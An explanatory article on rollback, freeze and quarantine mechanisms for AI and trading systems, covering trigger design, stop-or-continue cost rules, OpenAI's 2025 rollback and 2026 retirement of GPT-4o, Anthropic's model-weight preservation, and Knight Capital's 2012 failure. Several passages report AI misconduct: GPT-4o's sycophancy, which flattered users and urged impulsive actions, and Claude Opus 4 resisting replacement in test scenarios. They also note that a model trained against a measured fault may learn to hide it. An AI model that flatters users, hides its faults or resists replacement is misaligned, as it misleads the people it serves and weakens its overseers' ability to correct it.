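# Rollback, freeze and quarantine mechanisms for AI systems and the investments behind them

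## What rollback, freeze and quarantine mean

Rollback, freeze and quarantine are ways to reverse or halt a decision about a technical system. A rollback returns a model, program, plan or budget to an earlier known state. A freeze temporarily stops changes to a system, use of it, or further spending on it. A quarantine isolates a suspect component, agent, dataset or experiment while everything around it keeps running. Software engineers have used all three for decades. Companies and governments now also apply them to artificial intelligence (AI) models, to agents (programs in which a model takes actions such as editing files or making payments) and to the investments behind them.

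Claude Code, a programming tool in which an AI model edits a user's files, has an everyday form of rollback. According to its maker, Anthropic, the tool can back up each file before the model edits it. Each request that starts a new turn then marks a checkpoint, a saved state from which work can resume. If the user rewinds to a checkpoint, the tool deletes the files the model has created since then and restores the ones it modified. The user can also create a fork, a separate copy of the session, to try another approach without changing the original.

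An attack on LiteLLM in March 2026 led to both a quarantine and a freeze. LiteLLM is a free software library that lets programs call AI models from many companies. Attackers had put code that steals passwords and access keys into two versions of it on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public collection from which programmers install such libraries. After thirteen reports from worried users, PyPI quarantined LiteLLM, which blocked new installations of it but left the rest of the index open (PyPI, 2026). FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), a running account by the company that first reported the malware, records that the quarantine ended the same day, after the two versions were removed. LiteLLM's makers then froze all new releases until they had finished a wider security review and confirmed that their way of publishing was safe, according to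 their statement in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, a university's notice to its users.

### The five parts of a trigger

A trigger is a condition that requires or starts one of these actions when it is met. A complete trigger has five parts, all of which appear in Google's two-page *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018). The policy sets rules for an imaginary mobile game whose operators promise that 99.9% of requests will succeed. The remaining 0.1% is the "error budget", so if players send a million requests in four weeks, a thousand may fail.

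| Part | What it settles | In the policy by Thurgood |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | What somebody measures | The share of requests that fail |
| Threshold | The value that sets off the action | More failures in four weeks than the error budget allows |
| Action and scope | What stops and what may go on | All changes and releases stop, except security fixes and repairs of the most urgent faults |
| Authority | Which person or program may act | The team that runs the game; the chief technology officer settles disputes |
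| Exit condition | What must be true before the stop ends | The service is back within its target |

Thurgood attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes, so a team that stops changing the software removes the most likely cause of the next outage.

Google Cloud describes a procedure that names who has authority at each step. An automated alert first warns the reliability engineers, who call in the developers if they need help. The engineers may block releases once the month's budget has run out and nobody has found the cause. But naming people in a document is not enough to give them authority. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on the control of advanced AI, argues that people hold real authority only while they have the information, independence, time and practical power to use it. The paper discusses boards of directors and governments, but the same applies to an engineer on night duty.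 When a program does the stopping, somebody still has to be responsible for the rule it follows. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) want the organisation's governing body to set the condition that halts an agent, rather than leave it as a number a developer typed into the code. They also want each halt to preserve the agent's state, so that investigators can see what went wrong.

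A threshold is of little use if people can move it once they dislike the result. *MMLA* (2026), a design for AI systems that update themselves, therefore treats a stop condition as invalid if anyone relaxes it after a bad result without recording a new protocol. AI companies' safety policies contain looser triggers, known as if-then commitments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a developer that commits to tightening security, restricting a model's release and monitoring its use in real time if it finds that the model can meaningfully help novices make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This example has a signal, an action and a rough threshold, but it has no exit condition and no one assigned to decide what "meaningfully" means.

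### Internal state and outside effects

A rollback can restore only what someone arranged to save. Claude Code's rewind feature, for example, tracks edits that the model makes with its file-editing tools. Anthropic warns that rewinding will generally not restore a file that the model changed by running a system command.

In *The Transaction Concept*, the database researcher Jim Gray (1981) sorted a computer's actions into three kinds. "Unprotected" actions, such as writing to a temporary file, don't need to be undone. The system can undo "protected" actions, such as changing a database record, because it keeps a log of the old values. "Real" actions cannot be undone. Gray's examples were cash dispensers and airplane wings, and in a later interview with the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, he added drilling a hole in metal and firing a missile.

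Rollback restores a system's internal state, meaning its code, settings, records or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). This takes preparation. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends a tested recovery procedure instead of an instruction to restore the old prompt, because an agent also depends on its memory format, tool versions and request routing, all of which may have changed in the meantime.

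Restoring an agent's earlier state does not undo its effects on the world. The recipient may already have read an email by the time the sender recalls it. Darapaneni and colleagues therefore treat reversibility as a judgement about the world, not the database. The most that anyone can do about a committed effect is to offset it with a compensating action, such as a refund. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines rollback as returning the agent to a checkpoint and running a compensating action, where one is available, for each outside effect since then. Often none is available, so it is safer to separate proposing an action from carrying it out. In *MMLA*, a new version of an agent may make proposals inside a sealed test environment, but an independently governed program decides which of them to carry out.

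After the LiteLLM attack, the index was clean by evening, but lifting the quarantine did not help people whose keys had already been stolen. Programmers and their automated systems had downloaded the bad versions more than 119,000 times during the attack, and PyPI explains that attackers use stolen keys to break into further software projects.

### When stopping is worth the cost

Suppose that stopping a system costs C, whether or not anything is wrong with it, and that stopping a faulty system avoids a loss L. Let p be the probability of a fault. Carrying on then has an expected cost of p × L, while stopping costs C. Stopping is cheaper when

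p × L > C, or p > C/L.

Weather forecasters have long used this rule to decide when a warning is worthwhile. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies it to Aesop's fable. If the villagers lose $60 worth of work by running up the hill and a wolf would kill $600 worth of sheep, the boy should shout whenever he thinks there is at least a 10% chance of a wolf.

Suppose a company would lose 2 million by switching off an AI model for a few days, and 50 million by leaving a faulty one in service. It should switch the model off when the probability of a fault exceeds 2/50, or 4%. At 3%, the expected loss from leaving it running is 1.5 million, which is less than the 2 million lost by switching it off, so the company should keep it running. At 10%, the expected loss rises to 5 million, and the company should switch it off.

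A company that follows this rule will often stop a model that turns out to be sound. If the probability of a fault is exactly 4% on each of a hundred occasions, stopping every time costs 200 million, and the four real faults would have cost the same amount. The company therefore breaks even with 96 false alarms, and at any higher probability it gains. The rule also assumes that stopping prevents the whole loss. If half the damage is already done, stopping a faulty model saves only 25 million and the threshold doubles to 8%.

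All three quantities are estimates. If the company cannot tell whether a fault would cost 20 million or 200 million, its threshold could be anywhere from 1% to 10%. Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026), in *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, faced the same difficulty when they weighed closing volcanoes to visitors against the deaths an eruption might cause, because the official value of a life is $2.7 million in New Zealand and $12.5 million in the United States. They varied the costs over several orders of magnitude and found that acting on forecasts was still worthwhile across the plausible range, so rough figures may still be useful. The probability may be harder to estimate. At Whakaari, a volcano in New Zealand, the best threshold on their model's output stayed near 0.85 to 0.90 even as they changed the assumed costs. If the output were a true probability, the best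 threshold should have moved with C/L, so the output was probably closer to a score. A company's fault detector may well produce the same sort of number.

The rule gives poor guidance on irreparable losses because it works by averaging over many decisions. Ardid and colleagues estimate that forecasts could have cut losses at Ontake, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, by about 90% despite 40 false alarms. However, they tested this on a single eruption, and they note that frequent false alarms are worthwhile only over a long enough period. A company bankrupted by a fault has no later decisions to average over, and later successes cannot reverse deaths. Entering a larger L does not solve the problem, because as L grows, C/L shrinks towards zero, until the slightest suspicion is reason enough to stop everything. The rule also leaves out the value of what people learn during a pause,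 which is why investors sometimes put a value on waiting.

Designers usually set alarm thresholds very low so as to miss nothing, which produces many false alarms. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* draws on many earlier experiments to report that operators who hear many false alarms trust the system less, react more slowly and respond less often. Roulston and Smith include this effect when they calculate the best threshold. In their simplest model, people obey a larger share of warnings when the threshold is higher, half of them at a threshold of 50% but only 4% at a threshold of 4%. If all probabilities of danger are equally common, the best threshold for a cost ratio of 4% then rises to about 58%.

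That figure depends heavily on how quickly people lose patience, which Roulston and Smith admit is poorly understood. They find that raising the threshold saves less than 5% when confident forecasts are rare and users are very intolerant. The evidence from drivers is also mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which false alarms made drivers less likely to heed a warning, and others in which the rate of false alarms made little difference. Before lowering a threshold, a company should count the stops that people ignored, but it shouldn't copy the 58% figure. Giving a program the authority to stop solves only part of the problem, since tired operators can switch it off.

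### Collingridge's dilemma

Applying the rule requires a probability and a loss, and with a new technology people may know neither. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980): "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, 2025). By the time the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts his example of the car. In 1908, anyone could have altered its design cheaply, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. By the time everyone could see the pollution, so much else depended on the car that changing it meant changing many other things too.

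Collingridge's answer to the dilemma was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, since people will make mistakes they cannot predict. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and fix it at little expense. He also advised keeping several options open, building many small units instead of a few large ones, and choosing low fixed costs when nobody knows what a correction would cost. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) criticizes later writers for citing the dilemma but neglecting this advice.

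One such response is to write triggers beforehand. The people writing them don't need to predict whether a harm will happen. They only have to agree on what evidence would make them stop, and they can do so before customers and revenue depend on the system. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that if-then commitments, apart from the testing they require, need not slow AI development until the condition is met. Stopping must still be possible at that point, so *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes that no deployment should ever create a dependency that prevents safe rollback or emergency shutdown.

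The limit is that nobody can list every fault in advance. Croy raised a similar objection to Collingridge, arguing that being able to correct mistakes costs money, and people who cannot predict the mistakes cannot tell how much to spend. Nobody in 1908 could have written a threshold for air pollution, because nobody had the foresight or the instruments to monitor it. Croy concluded that some prediction is indispensable, and that developers should pursue some options that are easy to correct without requiring every technology to be.

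A trigger can cover some unlisted faults if it is tied to the limits of what people have tested. Under one rule in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, if an AI system has worked on problems outside its validated range and losses have followed, its operators quarantine all of that work until they have redone or checked it. They don't need to identify the fault in advance to apply this rule, but someone must know where the validated range ends. Other faults are found only because a person notices something odd, as LiteLLM's users did, and the stop then depends on someone with the authority to act for an unlisted reason.

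## OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o in 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began rolling it back four days later. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which OpenAI published the week of the rollback, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

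### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI updates a model by training it further. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt and several reward signals score them. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the April update, OpenAI combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

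To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the main signal scores an accurate answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while two new signals each score the accurate answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9.

| Signals and their weights | Accurate answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal alone | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Main signal 70%, one new signal 30% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Main signal 40%, two new signals 30% each | 0.62 | 0.78 |

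Either new signal passes a test by itself, because the accurate answer still scores higher. With both, training rewards flattery.

OpenAI tested the combined model with offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, and with safety tests aimed mostly at malicious users. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with everyone else's. The evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. But none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.

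The only warning came from the experts who talk to each model before release, in sessions that OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed their concerns against the favourable numbers and launched the update, which it later called "the wrong call". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a comment on OpenAI's account, the software developer Willison (2025) also considered this decision the biggest mistake.

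Even a small probability of a fault was reason enough for OpenAI to wait. The existing GPT-4o worked, so a week's delay would have done the company little harm, whereas a fault would reach hundreds of millions of people. A vague feeling is still weak evidence, and a company that stopped for every such feeling would release very little.

### A prompt change, then a full rollback

OpenAI started releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It monitored feedback and early use for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took around 24 hours. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reproduces a Tuesday post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that free users had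 the old version back and that paying users would follow, hopefully the same day.

A system prompt is text that the operator places before every conversation. Changing it is fast because the operator only has to distribute a few lines of text, while the same model keeps running on the same machines. It is a less complete fix than a rollback because the model's weights don't change. The tendency that training produced remains, and an instruction not to flatter only partly offsets it. OpenAI said the change mitigated "much of the negative impact".

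To replace the model itself, engineers have to load different weights onto the machines that run it while keeping enough machines in service to answer everyone. OpenAI spread the work over a day to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. A hasty rollback can make a failure worse, as happened at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012.

People had used the faulty version for about four days, some of them for personal advice. The rollback could not undo any action that anyone had already taken based on its answers.

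In its account of the rollback, OpenAI mentions no trigger written beforehand and does not name the person who decided. It acted on a mixture of users' complaints and internal data, and nobody had set a threshold. Afterwards OpenAI announced six improvements to its process, including adding tests for sycophancy and letting concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. In 2026 it did cancel a release in its Astra series before launch. None of the six improvements sets a condition for rolling back a model after release.

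OpenAI made a smaller rollback in June 2025, when it withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company did so because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. OpenAI had meant only to improve the length of the model's answers. The monitoring caught the fault because it already tracked content flags.

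### Releasing a model so that it can be withdrawn

Engineers limit the damage from a bad version by releasing it in stages. Google's guide *Canarying Releases* describes giving a new version to a small part of a service, the canary, and comparing it for a limited time with the rest, the control. If the new version fails 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, the overall error rate is 1%. Google advises running both versions at the same time, because operators who compare the week before a full release with the week after cannot tell whether the new version or some other event caused a difference.

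OpenAI's A/B test was a staged release of this kind, but the company then expanded the update from a small number of users to all of them in about a day. Its two days of monitoring came after everyone had the update. If OpenAI had stopped at 5% of users over that weekend, the update would have reached about 25 million weekly users instead of 500 million, and enough of them might still have complained to reveal the problem.

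A quick rollback also requires the old version to still be running. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers this to companies that run AI models on its machines. The new version runs on one group of machines, called a fleet, while the old version's fleet stays available. During an observation period, which AWS calls baking, a program watches alarms that the customer has set up. If one goes off, the program automatically returns all traffic to the old fleet. AWS's *Auto-Rollback Configuration and Monitoring* warns that this does not work if the customer has set no alarms, and that an alarm covering both fleets will end the release even if the old fleet caused the errors. The arrangement is expensive for large models because it ties up extra machines. Once operators put those machines to other use, a rollback requires loading the old version again.

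Designers must also decide what happens when measurements stop arriving. AppConfig, an AWS tool for changing a program's settings, rolls back when an alarm goes off or has too little data, according to AWS's *Monitoring deployments for automatic rollback*. This is the cautious choice, since a crashed system may send no readings. The sample alarms in AWS's guide for AI models treat missing data as harmless. That can suit a model with few users, which records no errors at night because nobody is using it. During a release, though, the cautious setting is usually better because a false alarm only delays an update while the old version keeps working.

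*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) explains that Google's own checking program normally gives each new version a verdict of "pass" or "fail", but returns "none" if it could not reach a verdict because its infrastructure was unavailable. The program also learns what is normal for each system. If a team keeps retrying a release that has failed, the program eventually counts the dangerous behaviour as normal and stops flagging it, so repeated attempts can loosen a threshold unintentionally.

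*Statement 36*, part of an Australian government standard for AI systems, recommends automatic rollback for predefined critical failures and human judgement for others. OpenAI had not defined sycophancy as a failure that should stop a release, so it needed human judgement.

### How many observations a test needs

Rare faults are hard to detect even when a company measures them. Suppose that 0.1% of the old version's responses are harmful and that the new version doubles this to 0.2%. An engineer wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise (the test's power) and accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference, in either direction, where none exists. The number of responses needed from each version is approximately

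n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 is the value for a 5% two-sided test and 0.84 is the value for 80% power. With p₁ = 0.001 and p₂ = 0.002, this gives

n ≈ 7.85 × 0.002995 / 0.000001 ≈ 23,500.

At that size, the engineer should expect about 24 harmful responses from the old version and 47 from the new one. Even then, the engineer would miss the doubling in one test out of five. About 1,060 responses from each version would be enough to detect a larger rise, from 0.1% to 1%.

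ChatGPT is large enough to collect 23,500 responses from each version quickly, but a person would need about 780 hours to grade all 47,000 at one minute each. Companies therefore use programs to do the grading, and these programs make mistakes. If a grader catches every harmful response but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, the measured rates are about 1.1% and 1.2%. The engineer then needs about 182,000 responses from each version, nearly eight times as many. The formula also assumes independent observations. Replies in the same conversation are not independent, so the engineer should count conversations or users instead.

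Measuring more things also makes false alarms more likely. Google recommends perhaps no more than a dozen metrics for a staged release. If a company applied the 5% test to twelve unrelated metrics, a sound version would show at least one false difference 46% of the time (1 − 0.95¹²).

OpenAI's A/B test recorded ratings, preferences and usage, and a flattering model can do well on all three. Because the test did not measure flattery itself, adding more users would only have made the company more confident that people liked the update. OpenAI also said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. A longer test would have corrected that only if it measured effects that build up over time.

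Even a simple error can go unnoticed for weeks. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time at two settings and accidentally shortened it at a third, "Extended". It restored the earlier level for "Extended" on 4 February.

OpenAI was measuring sycophancy by the time it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, and *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the launch, quotes its results. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early tests with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The commentary welcomes the improvement but warns that training against one visible fault may teach a model to hide it better. A measure gradually becomes less useful for detecting a fault when developers also train against it.

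### The removal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI's second reversal concerned GPT-4o as a whole. When it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT as each account received the new one. Old conversations reopened in GPT-5. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that OpenAI gave no notice period. OpenAI wanted to replace a confusing menu of models with a system that picked one automatically. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the application programming interface (API), which lets other programs use OpenAI's models.

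Users protested at once, many of them on social media under #keep4o. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that some people cancelled their subscriptions. On 8 August Altman promised to restore the model for Plus subscribers and said that OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to support it. On 12 August he announced that all paying users had it by default again and promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. He also admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*. The quick return was probably easier because OpenAI was still running GPT-4o for developers.

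Altman had said that usage would inform the decision to retire GPT-4o, but not how low it would have to fall. OpenAI (2026) gave a figure only when it announced the retirement on 29 January 2026, reporting that 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth, and that newer models now had more personality and more ways to adjust it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February but let business and education customers keep using it in their own customised chatbots until 3 April, according to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

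If the 0.1% figure covers all users, most of them could not have chosen GPT-4o, because most people use ChatGPT for free and OpenAI had restored the model only to paying users. And 0.1% of several hundred million people is still several hundred thousand. The figure shows that relatively few people would lose the model, but it doesn't measure how much each of them would lose.

| What OpenAI withdrew | Date | Notice |
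|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | 7 August 2025 | None |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, again | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| The latest ChatGPT version of GPT-4o in the API | 17 February 2026 | 91 days |
| The remaining dated versions in the API | 14 January 2027 (planned) | 92 days |

Fifteen days' notice was short, given the promise of "plenty of notice". OpenAI's *Deprecations* shows that developers had three months to stop using the latest ChatGPT version. OpenAI has again given three months' notice for the final shutdown in January 2027, although its current policy is to give at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline.

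The dated versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI kept did not include the model people had been using in ChatGPT. In March 2025, OpenAI said it planned to bring that month's improvements to a dated version, but Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, found that the newest dated version was still from November 2024. As a result, since 17 February 2026, developers who want GPT-4o have been able to choose only versions older than the one many users protested to keep.

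### Attachment and the cost of withdrawal

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts from the #keep4o protest against GPT-4o's withdrawal, dated 6 to 14 August 2025. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical purposes, and about 27% described a personal attachment. One user, who had a companion named Rui in ChatGPT, wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui", so even a more capable model was no substitute for that user.

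Wu covered a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to sort 61,846 posts. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship and 28% mentioned the lack of an equivalent alternative. Only 2% of all posts with interpretable text were mainly about switching to something else. The protest peaked around the model's retirement in February, so six more months with it had not made the most committed users more willing to give it up. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some had begun building their own versions of it.

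Both studies sampled only people who chose to post under a protest tag (381 accounts in Lai's and 6,270 in Wu's), so neither can show how common such attachment was among ChatGPT's users. They do show how a sudden removal can harm the people it affects most.

How OpenAI removed the model also mattered. In Lai's sample, 52% of the posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed" also made claims about users' rights, compared with about 15% of posts with little or no such language. Only 31 posts used the strongest wording, so this evidence is suggestive at best. Lai recommends archives, optional access to old models and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new one. These measures would make a withdrawal less harmful to users without letting them block it.

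Attachment may also be a sign of harm. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a comparison of GPT models' psychological safety, cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. The paper interprets the protest as grief rather than a rational judgement that the new model was less capable. Days before removing GPT-4o, OpenAI had acknowledged that the model sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. The people most at risk from the model may therefore also have been those most hurt by losing it. But grief does not explain the complaints of people whose work had suffered. Even a harmful attachment is a reason to withdraw a model gradually, with support for those who depend on it.

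OpenAI tried a narrower measure in September 2025, when it began moving sensitive or emotional conversations to another model, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. This was a kind of quarantine, since it kept GPT-4o out of the riskiest conversations and left it available for the rest. The switching became one of the protesters' grievances.

The two reversals differ mainly in how long people had used the version OpenAI withdrew. The April update had been in service for days, and removing it addressed complaints users were already making. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it. By then people had built work and relationships around it, much as cities had grown up around the car in Collingridge's example. A company that expects to withdraw a model should therefore look for faults early and tell users from the start how long they can rely on it.

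### Preserving retired models

Anthropic has tried to keep part of this decision reversible. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, it promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of every model it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Without the weights, nobody could restore a retired model exactly, because retraining on the same data would not reproduce it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, knew of no other AI laboratory that had gone as far, but wanted practical ways for people to keep using old models.

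Anthropic says it made the promise partly because some users value particular models and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. It also cites the possibility, which it calls speculative, that models have morally relevant preferences. Another reason is that in fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 engaged in what Anthropic calls "concerning misaligned behaviors" when it faced replacement and had no other way to prevent it. Rollback requires developers to be able to replace a model without resistance, and Anthropic hopes that gentler retirements will make such behaviour less likely.

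Anthropic's commitment to keep model weights does not keep the models in service. According to its *Model deprecations*, the company gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, after which requests to it fail. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, retired on 30 November 2026, and a business that built a product on it can no longer return to it, even though Anthropic still has the weights. Anthropic hopes to make past models publicly available again "at some point", but it has set no date or conditions, and it alone will decide. The commitment also does not address the system prompts, tools and other software that shaped how a model behaved in use, or what happens to the weights if the company closes.

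Storing weights is cheap, but the cost of serving models to the public grows roughly in proportion to the number of models served. Anthropic has so far made one exception, Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026 but kept available to paying users of its chatbot and, on request, to developers. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that the company chose this model because many users and researchers were especially fond of it, and that the company is not committing to do the same for other models.

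## Automated trading: Knight Capital's failed rollback and the rules for market halts

Stock exchanges and trading firms have a longer record of rollbacks and freezes than AI companies do. Their automated systems follow fixed instructions and are not modern AI, but they make a useful comparison because their triggers are precise and economists have studied them closely. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o restored a version that still worked, but when the trading firm Knight Capital attempted a similar rollback on 1 August 2012, it made its fault worse.

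### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, reconstructed the failure in an order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The program that failed, SMARS, was an order router. It took a customer's order, the "parent", and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges until it had bought or sold enough shares. Its code still contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had counted the shares traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of SMARS and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would send child orders indefinitely if anything activated it.

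In 2012 Knight wrote code to let its customers join a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. Knight meant the code to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, to switch on the new function. From 27 July it installed the code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required such a check. This staged release had little chance of revealing the fault because the programme had not begun and customers were not yet sending orders for it.

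At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, one of Knight's internal systems began sending staff emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

When trading began, the seven updated servers handled the flagged orders correctly, while the eighth ran Power Peg. Knight's technology staff looked for the cause while the system was still connected to the market. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven updated servers. Flagged orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

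In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies. This left Knight with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and about $3.15 billion of unintended short positions. It lost more than $460 million.

### Why the old version was unsafe

The old code had been safe only while nobody was using the flag. Because it had caused no trouble for years, removing the new code must have looked like a return to a known safe state.

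| Code on the server | Flag on the order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Not in use | Power Peg stays dormant |
| New | "Yes" | SMARS handles the order correctly |
| Old | "Yes" | Power Peg sends child orders without limit |

Knight restored the old code but kept accepting orders with the flag set to "yes". To restore the earlier state, it also needed to stop those orders. Automating the rollback, as AWS does for AI models, would only have spread the fault sooner. A company that plans to return to an old version therefore needs to test it with current settings and requests.

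A freeze would have been safer than the rollback, because Knight could have disconnected SMARS without first diagnosing the fault. Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it malfunctioned, and the SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million position limit. This limit could have served as a threshold for halting trading, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. The final positions came to about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. At that morning's average pace, SMARS would have passed the limit in about a second. Senior staff saw the position growing when the market opened, but their monitoring tool raised no alarms, did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Another of Knight's trading groups already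 had strategies that shut down automatically at set limits.

The SEC found that a simple second check of the installation or monitoring of the emails could have prevented the failure. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault without asking whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

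In 37 stocks, Knight's orders made up more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have. The firm paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their access to markets.

### How the US market stops

Since 1988, the year after a crash in which the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in one day, the US stock market has had a written rule for halting trading in all shares. The rule, known as a circuit breaker, currently applies when the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, has fallen by a set percentage since the previous day's close.

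| Fall in the S&P 500 | Length of the halt |
|---|---|
| 7% | 15 minutes |
| 13% | 15 minutes |
| 20% | The rest of the trading day |

The two shorter halts can each happen only once a day, and neither applies from 3:25 p.m. until the 4 p.m. close. A program checks the index every second and notifies the exchanges when the index crosses a threshold. The exchanges then halt trading in more than 9,000 securities. After 15 minutes, each share's main exchange holds an auction, in which it collects buy and sell orders and looks for a price at which to match them.

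Before 2020 the US had used its circuit breaker on only one day, in 1997. In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, the 7% threshold stopped trading four times in ten days. At the SEC's request, exchanges and trading firms studied these halts in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

| Date in March 2020 | Time of the halt | Lowest point that day | Fall at the close |
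|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | −8.0% | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | −9.6% | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | −12.2% | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | −9.8% | 5.2% |

The halts stopped share trading almost at once, but related markets took longer to stop. Staff at CME, the exchange for S&P 500 futures, learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped trading by hand about a minute later. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in those gaps, and CME let all of them stand. But options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that had reached the central reporting system after the halts began, in effect rolling them back.

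The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. Prices became steadier after each reopening, but they might have done so without a halt. The group also included the exchanges that operate the rule. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compared stocks more formally and found mixed effects. Immediately after reopening, prices were more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider, but trading volume rose and investors bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest.

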